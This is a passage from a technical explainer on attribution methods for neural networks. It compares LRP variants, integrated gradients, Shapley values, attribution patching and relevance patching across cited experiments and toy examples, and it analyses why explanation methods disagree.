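You et al. tested whether the order of multiplication matters in a trained network as well as in a toy product. They built two small attention networks without a softmax and trained them to recognise handwritten MNIST digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, with about 85% accuracy. They differed only in whether they multiplied queries by keys first or keys by values first.

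LOO and IG gave identical scores for both networks, as they must. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had an average correlation of 0.79, which confirms that they depend on the wiring. The experiment doesn't measure how often this problem arises in practice. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so a programmer can't simply swap their order.

The correlations with LOO were worse, at 0.07 and −0.07 for AttnLRP on the two networks and −0.37 for IG. You et al. conclude that implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with LOO. The minus signs need some caution because You et al. rescaled each set of scores to sum to 1, which flips every sign if the original sum was negative.

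They then compared the methods on two versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that were trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. SST contains single sentences, and IMDB contains whole reviews. One of the methods, attention rollout, multiplies attention weights across layers and ignores the rest of the network. The table gives each method's average correlation with LOO.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
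|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

You et al. attribute CP-LRP's advantage on SST mainly to its skipping the softmax. They suggest two reasons why the softmax rule might fail. The first is that when all the logits are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly over tokens that have no real effect. This doesn't fit the rule when the logits are all zero, because the rule multiplies by the logit and so leaves no relevance to spread. The second reason is more convincing. The rule uses the slope of the softmax at the current logits, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole token.

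However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the softmax rule from that of the equal split at products, because CP-LRP changes both by giving the values all the relevance instead of half.

The results for individual layers also only partly support the claim by You and colleagues that switching to CP-LRP helps most in the middle and later layers. On SST, switching in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching in layers 1 to 6 raised it only to 0.29. But on IMDB, switching in layers 7 to 12 raised it from 0.25 to 0.26, switching in layers 1 to 6 raised it to 0.29, and switching in only the last two layers lowered it to 0.20.

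LOO is also only one possible target. It gives every factor of a product full credit, so agreement with LOO isn't evidence that a method is close to the Shapley value. The SST result is a good reason to use CP-LRP on short sentences instead of deleting tokens one at a time, which takes more compute. It doesn't show that CP-LRP is the better explanation in general, and AttnLRP did slightly better on SST when You and colleagues deleted several tokens in order.

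#### The case for AttnLRP

Achtibat and colleagues argue that CP-LRP can't explain why a model attended to one token instead of another, because it treats attention weights as constants even though they depend on the input. Their method, AttnLRP, also assigns relevance to the queries and keys, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. In their own faithfulness tests, it outperformed other methods on several language and vision transformers.

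Arras and colleagues ran a separate test that doesn't rely on deleting tokens. They used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, such as "is" and "are". The correct form depends on the verb's subject, so a good explanation of the difference between the two forms' logits should rank the subject highly. Each sentence's score is 1 divided by the subject's rank, so a subject ranked second scores 0.5. They averaged these scores over the sentences where the model chose correctly. ALTI-Logit, another method they tested, also holds attention weights fixed but doesn't trace relevance back through the layers between the attention layers.

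| Model | AttnLRP | LRP with fixed attention weights | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.71 | 0.64 | not tested |
| BERT-large | 0.58 | 0.52 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP, which holds attention weights fixed, on BERT and Llama, but worse on GPT-2. CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out (LOO) on BERT, so the preferred method can change with the test even when the architecture doesn't. The verb test also penalizes a correct explanation when the model chooses the right verb form by relying on another noun with the same number as the subject.

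That weakness probably doesn't explain the reversal on GPT-2, where both methods with fixed attention weights ranked the subject nearer the top than AttnLRP did. Arras and colleagues don't know the cause, since the three model families are built from similar components. So a good result for either method on one transformer family is weak evidence about how it will do on another.

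## Scoring internal components instead of inputs

White-box methods read a network's weights and activations, but the input scores they produce can be identical for networks that reach the answer in different ways. Here are two ways to compute the larger of two non-negative numbers:

- Network C: x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- Network D: x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (3, 1), both networks return 3. In network C, the neuron is off and x₁ goes straight to the output. In network D, x₂ goes straight to the output, contributing 1, and the neuron adds the other 2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the input scores are the same for both networks: 3 and 0 under IG, DeepLIFT and LRP-0, and 2.5 and 0.5 under Shapley values.

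The difference disappears because an input's score is the sum of its effects along every route to the output. In network D, LRP-0 gives x₂ a score of 1 along the direct route and −1 through the neuron, which sum to 0. In network C, x₂ scores 0 because its only route runs through a neuron that is off. KernelSHAP computes its scores from the network's inputs and outputs, without using the routes between them.

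Setting the neuron's activation to zero leaves network C's output at 3 but lowers network D's to 1. A method that scores components can therefore give the neuron a score of 0 in network C and 2 in network D.

### Choosing components, an output and an intervention

In a language model, the components can be whole layers, attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) or single neurons. Neurons are the smallest, but many respond to several things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so a user couldn't tell from a high score for that neuron which of the two mattered.

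Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of learned features. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing the activations accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. The resulting features are often easier to label than neurons. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 100 features accounted for most of a small model's performance on a grammar task, while roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

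SAEs also introduce errors. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the concept a researcher is looking for may not be among the learned features. Barez and colleagues list other problems, such as duplicate features and features that change with the random seed. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the part of the activations that some of their SAEs had failed to reproduce, the model's performance collapsed. That part has no labels, so a list of feature scores leaves out something the model's performance depends on.

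Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are legible and that researchers misread the early evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron. If so, neuron scores would be interpretable without an SAE. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch.

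The choice of output matters here as much as it does for inputs. Some attention heads raise the correct token's probability by lowering a rival token's logit. Such a head gets no credit if the output is the correct token's logit alone, but it does if the output is the difference between the two tokens' logits.

Researchers usually check these scores against activation patching. They run the network, overwrite one component's activation, recompute everything after it, and record the change in output. Cirillo and colleagues describe three common replacements: zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, and its activation on a different input. These replacements are baselines, with the same trade-offs as baselines for inputs.

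Cirillo and colleagues demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds and correctly labels one recording as rain. When they replace the output of its first feed-forward module (a block of ordinary neurons) with the output recorded for a vacuum cleaner, the vacuum-cleaner logit rises from 0.002 to 7.753 and the label changes to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third module instead also changes the label.

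Each of the three modules is enough on its own, so adding up their effects would count the same evidence more than once. The result also doesn't show that these modules recognise vacuum cleaners, because such early modules may carry much of the raw sound. If they do, replacing a module's whole output is close to replacing the input.

### Estimating the effect of patching

Patching takes a separate forward pass for each component, which is slow for a model with thousands of heads or millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

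estimated change = (a_patch − a_original) · ∂f/∂a

Here a is the component's activation, f is the output, and the gradient comes from the original run. This first-order estimate treats the output as a linear function of the activation. Apart from the sign, it is gradient × input applied to an internal activation, with the replacement value as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the formula measures the effect of removing the original activation.

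Attribution patching has the same weakness. In network A, x₁'s neuron has an activation of 3 at the input (3, 1), and the output is 1. Setting that neuron to zero lowers the output by 1, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 3 because it doesn't account for the last neuron switching off. In the reverse experiment, patching an activation of 3 into the run on (0, 1) raises the output from 0 to 1, but attribution patching predicts no change because the gradient at (0, 1) is zero.

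#### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP. In LRP, a component's relevance is its activation times ρ; RelP multiplies the change in activation by ρ instead. On a plain ReLU network with the LRP-0 rule, ρ is the gradient, so RelP would also predict a drop of 3 in network A. Any improvement must come from the parts of a transformer where ρ differs from the gradient.

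One of those parts is normalisation, which divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the normalised result unchanged. If the rest of the network depends only on that result, gradient × activation sums to zero over the layer, however much the layer matters. RelP avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant. It also uses output divided by input as the slope of the smooth activation functions that transformers use in place of ReLU, and halves the relevance at multiplicative gates.

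Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", which should continue with "Ben". They paired each of 100 prompts with a version in which the two names swap roles, and used the difference between the names' logits as the output. The table shows how closely each estimate correlates with real activation patching, listing attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

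| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

The improvement on feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 is very large. It comes from only two changes, because GPT-2 has no multiplicative gates and the experiment used no special rule for attention. For attention outputs, ordinary gradients were often already good enough.

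RelP is much less accurate on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test. It did well on the smaller Qwen2 model with the same rules, so the architecture alone can't explain the drop. Two sizes of one model aren't enough to show that size is the cause, but anyone using RelP on a large model should check a sample of its scores against real patching. These correlations also ignore scale, so estimates that were ten times too large for every component would still have a correlation of 1.

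### Shapley values over neurons

Neuron Shapley uses neurons or filters as the players instead of inputs. The value function can be the output for a single input, which explains one prediction, or accuracy on a test set, which measures a neuron's overall importance to the model. KernelSHAP's regression would also work for a user with access to the network, because it needs only the value of each sampled coalition.

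In network A, the neurons on x₁'s and x₂'s branches have activations of 3 and 1. If an absent neuron outputs zero, their Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, while zeroing them one at a time gives 1 and −1. If an absent neuron instead outputs its average activation, and those averages are 2 and 1, the scores become 1 and 0. The second neuron scores 0 because its activation equals its average. A statement that a neuron contributed −0.5 is therefore incomplete unless the user knows what value replaced its activation.

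Scoring neurons also requires a choice that scoring input features usually doesn't, because one neuron can feed another. Suppose neuron u feeds neuron w, which feeds the output, and all three have an activation of 1. If u is absent and w is present, w could either recompute its activation without u or keep the 1 it had in the original run.

- If w recomputes, the output is 1 only when both neurons are present, so each gets 1/2.
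- If w keeps its recorded value, u makes no difference and w gets the full 1.

Activation patching recomputes later activations after each change, which is the natural choice for measuring what the network would do. But each neuron's credit then depends on how many steps the researcher counts as players. Adding a third neuron to the same chain cuts each score to 1/3, although the network still does the same thing.

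The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 10⁴³ possible coalitions, even without counting neurons. Sampling helps, as it does when scoring inputs, but each sampled coalition still requires a forward pass on every input under study.

### Newer methods for scoring components

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, LTP, that scores every head and neuron in one forward and one backward pass, without a second input for comparison. LTP starts from the direction in the model's activations that raises the target token's logit and carries that direction back through the network with rules similar to AttnLRP's.

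On 200 sentences from the same naming task, LTP and activation patching scores for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B had an ordinary correlation of 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all the heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is mostly noise. Among the heads that do have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905. LTP is therefore good at finding the few heads that matter, but its ranking of the rest means little.

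Jantsch and colleagues also varied how LTP splits weight between the content that attention moves and the queries and keys that direct it. LTP worked best with 50–70% of the weight on content when scoring input tokens, but with only about 20% when scoring components. A propagation rule that makes good input heatmaps may therefore be a poor choice for components. In experiments that kept or removed the top-ranked components, a much simpler method, ranking heads by the size of their activations, beat LTP on the naming task (92.9 to 86.9) but lost on factual recall (92.8 to 123.5).

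*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) learns the ranking of components by training instead of deriving it from a propagation rule. Each training step picks a random number of components to keep. A soft mask leaves the highest-scoring ones running normally and moves the others towards their activations on a different input. Training then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The paper proves that the first gradient of this training is a form of gradient × input, and that one step of simple training gives, on average, a weighted form of IG. Further training moves the scores away from both.

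Matryoshka Attribution leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark with an average score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark's main measure divides the kept components' logit difference by the full model's and averages the result over subsets of different sizes. Subsets that matched the full model would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the kept components favour the answer much more strongly than the full model does, probably because the ranking leaves out components that work against it.

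That helps find what drives an answer, but it doesn't faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit, and add another measure that counts how often the kept components still favour the original answer.

### When methods agree with each other but not with the model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether good agreement between attribution methods is evidence that they are right. They used GPT-2 Small and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that splits the activations of layer 7 into 32,768 features.

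They first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a neural network with 32 hidden neurons. The network used only the 116 features that were active in at least 5% of reviews and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. They then used SHAP, IG and gradient × input to score the features by their effect on each probe's output, and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews.

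To test the scores, they raised one feature at a time, an intervention called steering, and measured how this shifted GPT-2's own next-word prediction between "wonderful" and "awful". For the neural probe, the methods' rankings of the 116 features by size of score had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The next table shows how well the scores predicted the steering effects. "Size" ignores signs, and "direction" includes them.

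| Probe and score | Size, steering the last token | Direction, steering the last token | Size, steering all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP, IG and gradient × input | 0.26 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| Linear: the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Neural: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 | 0.21 |
| Neural: IG | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Neural: gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

The three methods share a row for the linear probe because they are mathematically identical in that case. Only the correlations of 0.24, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.41 in the table remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after the correction.

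Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for testing them against interventions. That is sound advice, but the experiment supports it less strongly than one would think from the numbers, for two reasons.

The first is that averaging the scores let positive and negative values cancel. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value over the 2,000 reviews is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and its mean activation in the 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The averaged scores could therefore hardly have predicted direction. SHAP and IG also shared this error because they used the same background reviews, which may have made them agree more. Averaging the absolute values would have avoided the cancellation.

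Scores for individual reviews don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction of effects better. Among features active in a given review, they correlated only weakly with the effects of zeroing a feature (0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one), but the averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. The averaged scores predicted the size of effects about as well as the individual scores for the linear probe and clearly better for the neural one.

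The other reason is that the scores measure how features contribute to the probe's output, while the interventions measure their effect on GPT-2's output. A feature can help a probe recognise positive reviews without affecting which word GPT-2 writes next. The SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, so their low correlation can't come from errors in computing them. Attributing GPT-2's logit difference directly to the features would have been a cleaner test of the methods, as the RelP experiments did for the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers.

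The study also did not test KernelSHAP. Both SHAP variants it used were white-box methods. One uses the linear probe's weights, and the other, DeepSHAP, was applied to the neural probe. The results come from a single model, layer and task.

#### Insertions and deletions

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to 100 neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from 100 others. They checked whether the features whose activations had changed got higher scores than randomly chosen ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

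SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, even though GPT-2's word preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler explanation is that deleting a word turns off the features it activated, and a feature that is usually off scores close to zero when the baseline is an ordinary background. Using the original sentence as the baseline would reveal these features, but the test would then be circular, because the scores would be proportional to the changes they were meant to detect.

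The averaged scores, which are the same for every sentence, also reached 0.792, so scoring each sentence separately did not improve this result.

### From component scores to mechanisms

Even an accurate component score leaves much of the computation unexplained. The neuron in network D has a score of 2, which doesn't show that it subtracts one input from the other. Learning that requires finding out what the neuron responds to, where its output goes and how the parts combine. Researchers who study circuits, the connected groups of components behind a particular behaviour, try to do this, and component scores help them choose which components to examine.

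Extending such accounts to a whole model has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, but has turned to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Responding to Cammarata's essay, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

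Some newer tools use LRP. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in the backward passes of their J++ lens, which lists the concepts a model represents at an intermediate layer. They report that the lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than an earlier version based on ordinary gradients. The lens gives researchers words instead of scores to rank, but a concept's presence on the list doesn't show how much it contributed to the answer. Measuring that contribution still requires an intervention.

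## Finding out why two explanations disagree

When two methods rank different features highest for the same prediction, often neither is wrong, because they measure different quantities. The checks below show whether this has happened, and their order matters. The first four establish whether both methods are dividing up the same quantity. Sampling comes after them because more samples only bring each method closer to the quantity it estimates, and if those quantities differ, the disagreement will remain.

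| Check | How to test it | What a match rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Compare each list's total with the change in probability and in log-odds | Different scales or different classes |
| Same features | List the units each method scores | Pixels against patches, or columns against categories |
| Same baseline | Give both methods the same reference input or background cases | Comparisons with different things |
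| Same value function | Look at what replaces an absent feature | Credit that moves between correlated features |
| Enough samples | Repeat with new seeds and more steps | Random and numerical error |
| Same sharing rule | Compare whatever gap is left | Different ways of dividing a joint effect |

Suppose a prediction's log-odds rise from 0 at the baseline to 2.2 at the input, so its probability rises from 50% to 90%. Scores that sum to 2.2 explain the log-odds, and scores that sum to 0.4 explain the probability. Default settings can easily lead one method to explain the log-odds and another to explain the probability. Koenen and Wright (2024) note in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods for neural networks skip the final step, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. KernelSHAP explains whatever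 function the user passes to it, and that function often returns probabilities.

Two explanations can define features differently even for a simple table. A categorical feature such as "owns, rents or lives rent-free" may enter a network as three yes-or-no columns, each with its own score. Koenen and Wright add up these scores to get one score for the feature. This works well for IG, whose score for a group is always the sum of its members' scores. KernelSHAP can give a different score when the user adds up the columns than when the whole feature is a single player.

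Gradient × input and LRP-0 have no baseline setting, but both in effect compare the input with zero. A user can set KernelSHAP's baseline to zero to see whether the disagreement goes away, even where zero is a poor choice. Using an average applicant as the baseline is also different from using a set of 100 applicants. If KernelSHAP averages over the 100, the matching white-box score is IG averaged over the same 100.

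Standard white-box methods don't account for correlations between features, so none of them corresponds to conditional Shapley values. In text, the usual mismatch is that one method deletes a word, which shortens the sentence, while the other moves the word's embedding to zero, which leaves its position empty.

Sarpong and Commey similarly propose that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the two methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. Requiring the same path is too strict. Shapley values and IG follow different paths by definition, but if everything else matches, a gap between them shows that some of the model's features interact.

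### When the methods have to agree

For some functions, the sharing rule makes no difference. The simplest is a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c. Moving feature i from its baseline value bᵢ to its actual value changes the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

whatever values the other features have. Leave-one-out records this number directly, and the Shapley value is an average of identical copies of it. The gradient is wᵢ everywhere, so IG gives the same score, and so does DeepLIFT. Gradient × input and LRP-0 also match if the baseline is zero. With a set of background cases, the feature's mean takes the place of bᵢ.

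This makes a linear model a good test of the software. A user can fit one to the same features and run both explanation programs on it. If the scores differ, the cause must be a setting, sampling error or a bug, because both methods divide credit among the features in the same way when the model is linear.

An additive model, f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …, can be nonlinear in each feature but has no interactions between features. Adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), so this difference is its Shapley value. IG integrates the slope of gᵢ from bᵢ to xᵢ, which gives the same difference. Gradient × input no longer agrees. For x² at x = 3 with a baseline of zero, it gives 18, while the other two give 9. DeepLIFT is guaranteed to agree only if the network keeps the features on separate branches until it adds them up.

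Shapley values and IG also agree on functions that are linear in each variable separately, provided they use the same single baseline. Such a function can multiply different features together but never a feature by itself. A product of k features has the form c·u₁·u₂·…·uₖ, where uᵢ = xᵢ − bᵢ. It stays at zero until the last feature is added, and each feature is last in 1/k of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/k of the product. For IG, the gradient with respect to uᵢ at a fraction t of the way along the line from baseline to input is tᵏ⁻¹ times its final value. The average of tᵏ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so IG also gives each feature 1/k of the product. The study model, 3·book + 2·book·desk·lamp, has this form, and IG gives the same 11/3, 2/3 and 2/3 as the Shapley formula.

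LRP's ε rule matches DeepLIFT's Rescale rule when the network has no biases and its activation functions return zero for an input of zero, according to the survey *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025). In such a network, a baseline of zero makes every neuron zero in the baseline run, so the change in each activation is the activation itself.

#### Corners and diagonals

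With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. Single-baseline Shapley values use the model's output at the four corners, while IG uses the gradients along the diagonal from the baseline to the input. If the function is linear in each variable, the four corners determine its value everywhere inside the rectangle, so both methods use the same information. Other functions can have the same values at the corners but different gradients along the diagonal.

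For instance, 3·book + 2·book²·desk·lamp gives the same output as the original study model for all eight combinations of objects, because squaring 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged. The Shapley values therefore stay the same. IG changes to 4 for the book and 1/2 each for the desk and the lamp, because it evaluates the model at fractional inputs, such as half a book, where book² differs from book.

This matters in applications where the inputs are yes or no. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) use DeepSHAP to explain a network that corrects errors in a quantum computer. The network's inputs come from measured bits, and certain pairs of them together signal a dangerous error. IG would evaluate the network on fractional bits, which no measurement can return.

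Methods can also agree by accident, so agreement on one input is not evidence that they will agree on the next. Shapley values and IG both gave 1.5 and −0.5 for max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) at (3, 1), although that function meets none of the conditions above. At (4, 1), the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5, while IG gives about 2.67 and −0.67.

### How each method divides an interaction

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) use a Taylor expansion to explain how the methods differ outside these special cases. The expansion represents a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a product of powers of the features' changes from the baseline. Shapley values and IG both assign a term with only one feature, called an independent effect, entirely to that feature. When a term has several features, called an interaction, the two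 methods divide it among them differently.

The function f = x₁²·x₂ has only one term. Its output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Neither feature has any effect without the other, so whichever is added last contributes the full 1. Each feature is last in one of the two possible orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

At a fraction t of the way along the line used by IG, both features equal t. The gradient for x₁ is 2x₁x₂, or 2t², which averages 2/3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁², or t², which averages 1/3. IG likewise divides any other term in proportion to the features' powers.

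| Method | What each feature in a term receives | Scores for x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | the whole term | 1, 1 |
| Shapley values | an equal share | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | its power divided by the sum of the powers | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Gradient × input | the whole term times its power | 2, 1 |
| Equal-split relevance on (x₁·x₁)·x₂ | half at each multiplication | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Equal-split relevance on x₁·(x₁·x₂) | half at each multiplication | 3/4, 1/4 |

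Equal-split relevance is AttnLRP's rule for products, so its answer depends on how the programmer grouped the multiplication.

Most of these scores are sensible answers to some question. x₁²·x₂ is the volume of a box with a square base of side x₁ and height x₂. The Shapley values are equal because the box has no volume if either x₁ or x₂ is zero. If the box grows from nothing and keeps its shape, two-thirds of the volume comes from widening it and one-third from making it taller, as in IG. Making the base 1% wider in both directions adds about 2% to the volume, and making the box 1% taller adds 1%, which are the gradient × input scores. It is hard to find a similar question whose answer is 3/4 and 1/4.

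Grouping features can also produce a square. If the desk and the lamp become a single player called "furniture" and are brought in together, 2·book·desk·lamp behaves like 2·book·furniture². The two methods agree when the three objects are scored separately, but IG gives the furniture 4/3, the sum of its scores for the desk and the lamp, while the Shapley value for the pair is 1.

#### Fairness principles that don't pick a winner

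Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful attribution. It should account for nearly all of the expansion, assign no part of a term to a feature that isn't in it, and distribute each term exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods they examine, including Shapley values and IG, satisfy all three.

So the principles allow (1/2, 1/2), (2/3, 1/3) and (3/4, 1/4) for x₁²·x₂, and would also allow (0.9, 0.1). Deng and colleagues accept that meeting the principles doesn't make a method ideal, and say the right choice depends on the task. For example, they say Shapley values may suit images better because IG usually gives brighter pixels more of an interaction. The claim about brighter pixels doesn't follow from their formula, which depends on the powers and not on the values. If a pixel with value 1 multiplies a pixel with value 0.1, IG gives each half of the product.

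Their criticism of gradient × input also needs correcting. They say it covers only the first-order terms of the expansion, which contain a single feature to the power of one. But those terms use the gradient at the baseline, while gradient × input uses the gradient at the input. For x₁²·x₂, both partial derivatives are zero at the baseline (0, 0), so the first-order terms would give (0, 0), while gradient × input gives (2, 1). Gradient × input goes wrong on this function because it counts the interaction three times. The results for DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP cover only a single layer.

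Deng and colleagues argue in their 2025 survey that when methods disagree, some of them must be unfaithful, "assuming the uniqueness of a truly faithful attribution". The x₁²·x₂ example is a good reason to doubt that assumption. The function is fully known and there is no estimation error, yet there are at least two defensible ways to divide the output.

#### Finding the interactions

A user can look for an interaction between two features with four queries. Keep all the other features at the baseline and compute

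f(both) − f(x₁ only) − f(x₂ only) + f(neither)

Deng and colleagues prove that this quantity, which game theorists call the Harsanyi dividend, equals the sum of all the terms that contain exactly those two features. For x₁²·x₂ it is 1, so the entire output comes from the interaction. A clearly nonzero result means the two features have a joint effect that the two rules divide.

A dividend of zero is less conclusive, because terms can cancel. The function x₁²·x₂ − x₁·x₂² is zero at all four corners, so the dividend and both Shapley values are zero, but IG scores x₁ at 1/3 and x₂ at −1/3. A nonzero dividend doesn't guarantee a disagreement either, since both methods split x₁·x₂ equally between the two inputs.

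The lowest-order terms that Shapley values and IG divide differently are third-order terms such as u₁²·u₂, so the gap between the methods shrinks quickly as the baseline moves towards the input. In the x₁²·x₂ example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) halves its distance from the input and cuts the difference between x₁'s two scores to an eighth, from 1/6 to 1/48.

This also limits what one can learn from Deng and colleagues' test of their formulas. On small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the formulas reproduced the actual scores to within 0.8% for IG and 1.2% for Shapley values. But the baseline was the input plus a small random change, and the calculation stopped at second-order terms, up to which the two formulas are identical. The test therefore supports the expansion but couldn't have detected the difference between the sharing rules.

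ReLU networks have kinks, where a Taylor expansion doesn't exist, and Deng and colleagues rely on smooth approximations of these networks. For ReLU networks, counting powers therefore gives a rough guide but no exact formula. For example, min(x₁, x₂) has no Taylor expansion at (0, 0), so there are no powers to count, yet IG and Shapley values still divide it differently.

### How often explanations disagree in practice

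Krishna, Han and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Neely and colleagues had already reported low rank correlations between methods in 2021, but Krishna, Han and colleagues were the first to ask practitioners what they count as a disagreement and how they deal with it.

One study began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared most about which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether their scores were positive or negative. Twenty-four thought that the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared across methods.

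Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures of agreement and applied them to six methods: KernelSHAP, LIME, plain gradients, gradient × input, IG and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The two tabular datasets were COMPAS, which has seven features describing criminal defendants whom American courts score for risk of reoffending, and German Credit, which has twenty features describing loan applicants. The other datasets contained news sentences and photographs.

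On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for more than one defendant when applied to a neural network. The table shows some average rank correlations for text and images.

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| News sentences | LIME with the other methods | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News sentences | KernelSHAP with the other methods | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Photographs, in patches | KernelSHAP with LIME | 0.90 |
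| Photographs, in pixels | IG with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the study reports its results by dataset and by pair of methods and gives no overall median.

#### What the checks say about these results

Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different quantities. On the tabular data, gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with IG, but there was little agreement across the two pairs. The same split appeared for logistic regression, where the log-odds are a linear function of the features. Plain gradients rank features by the size of wᵢ, and IG ranks them by the size of wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Both are exact for this linear function, so approximation error can't explain the disagreement.

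Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the complexity of the model, because a complex model is harder to approximate. Disagreement was about as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, or stronger. But explanations of logistic regression also disagreed a good deal, so disagreement can be substantial even when the model is easy to approximate.

The image results also fail the features check, because KernelSHAP and LIME scored patches while the gradient methods scored pixels. The study therefore compared methods only within each of those two groups. The high figure for KernelSHAP and LIME and the low figure for IG and SmoothGrad come from different units as well as different methods.

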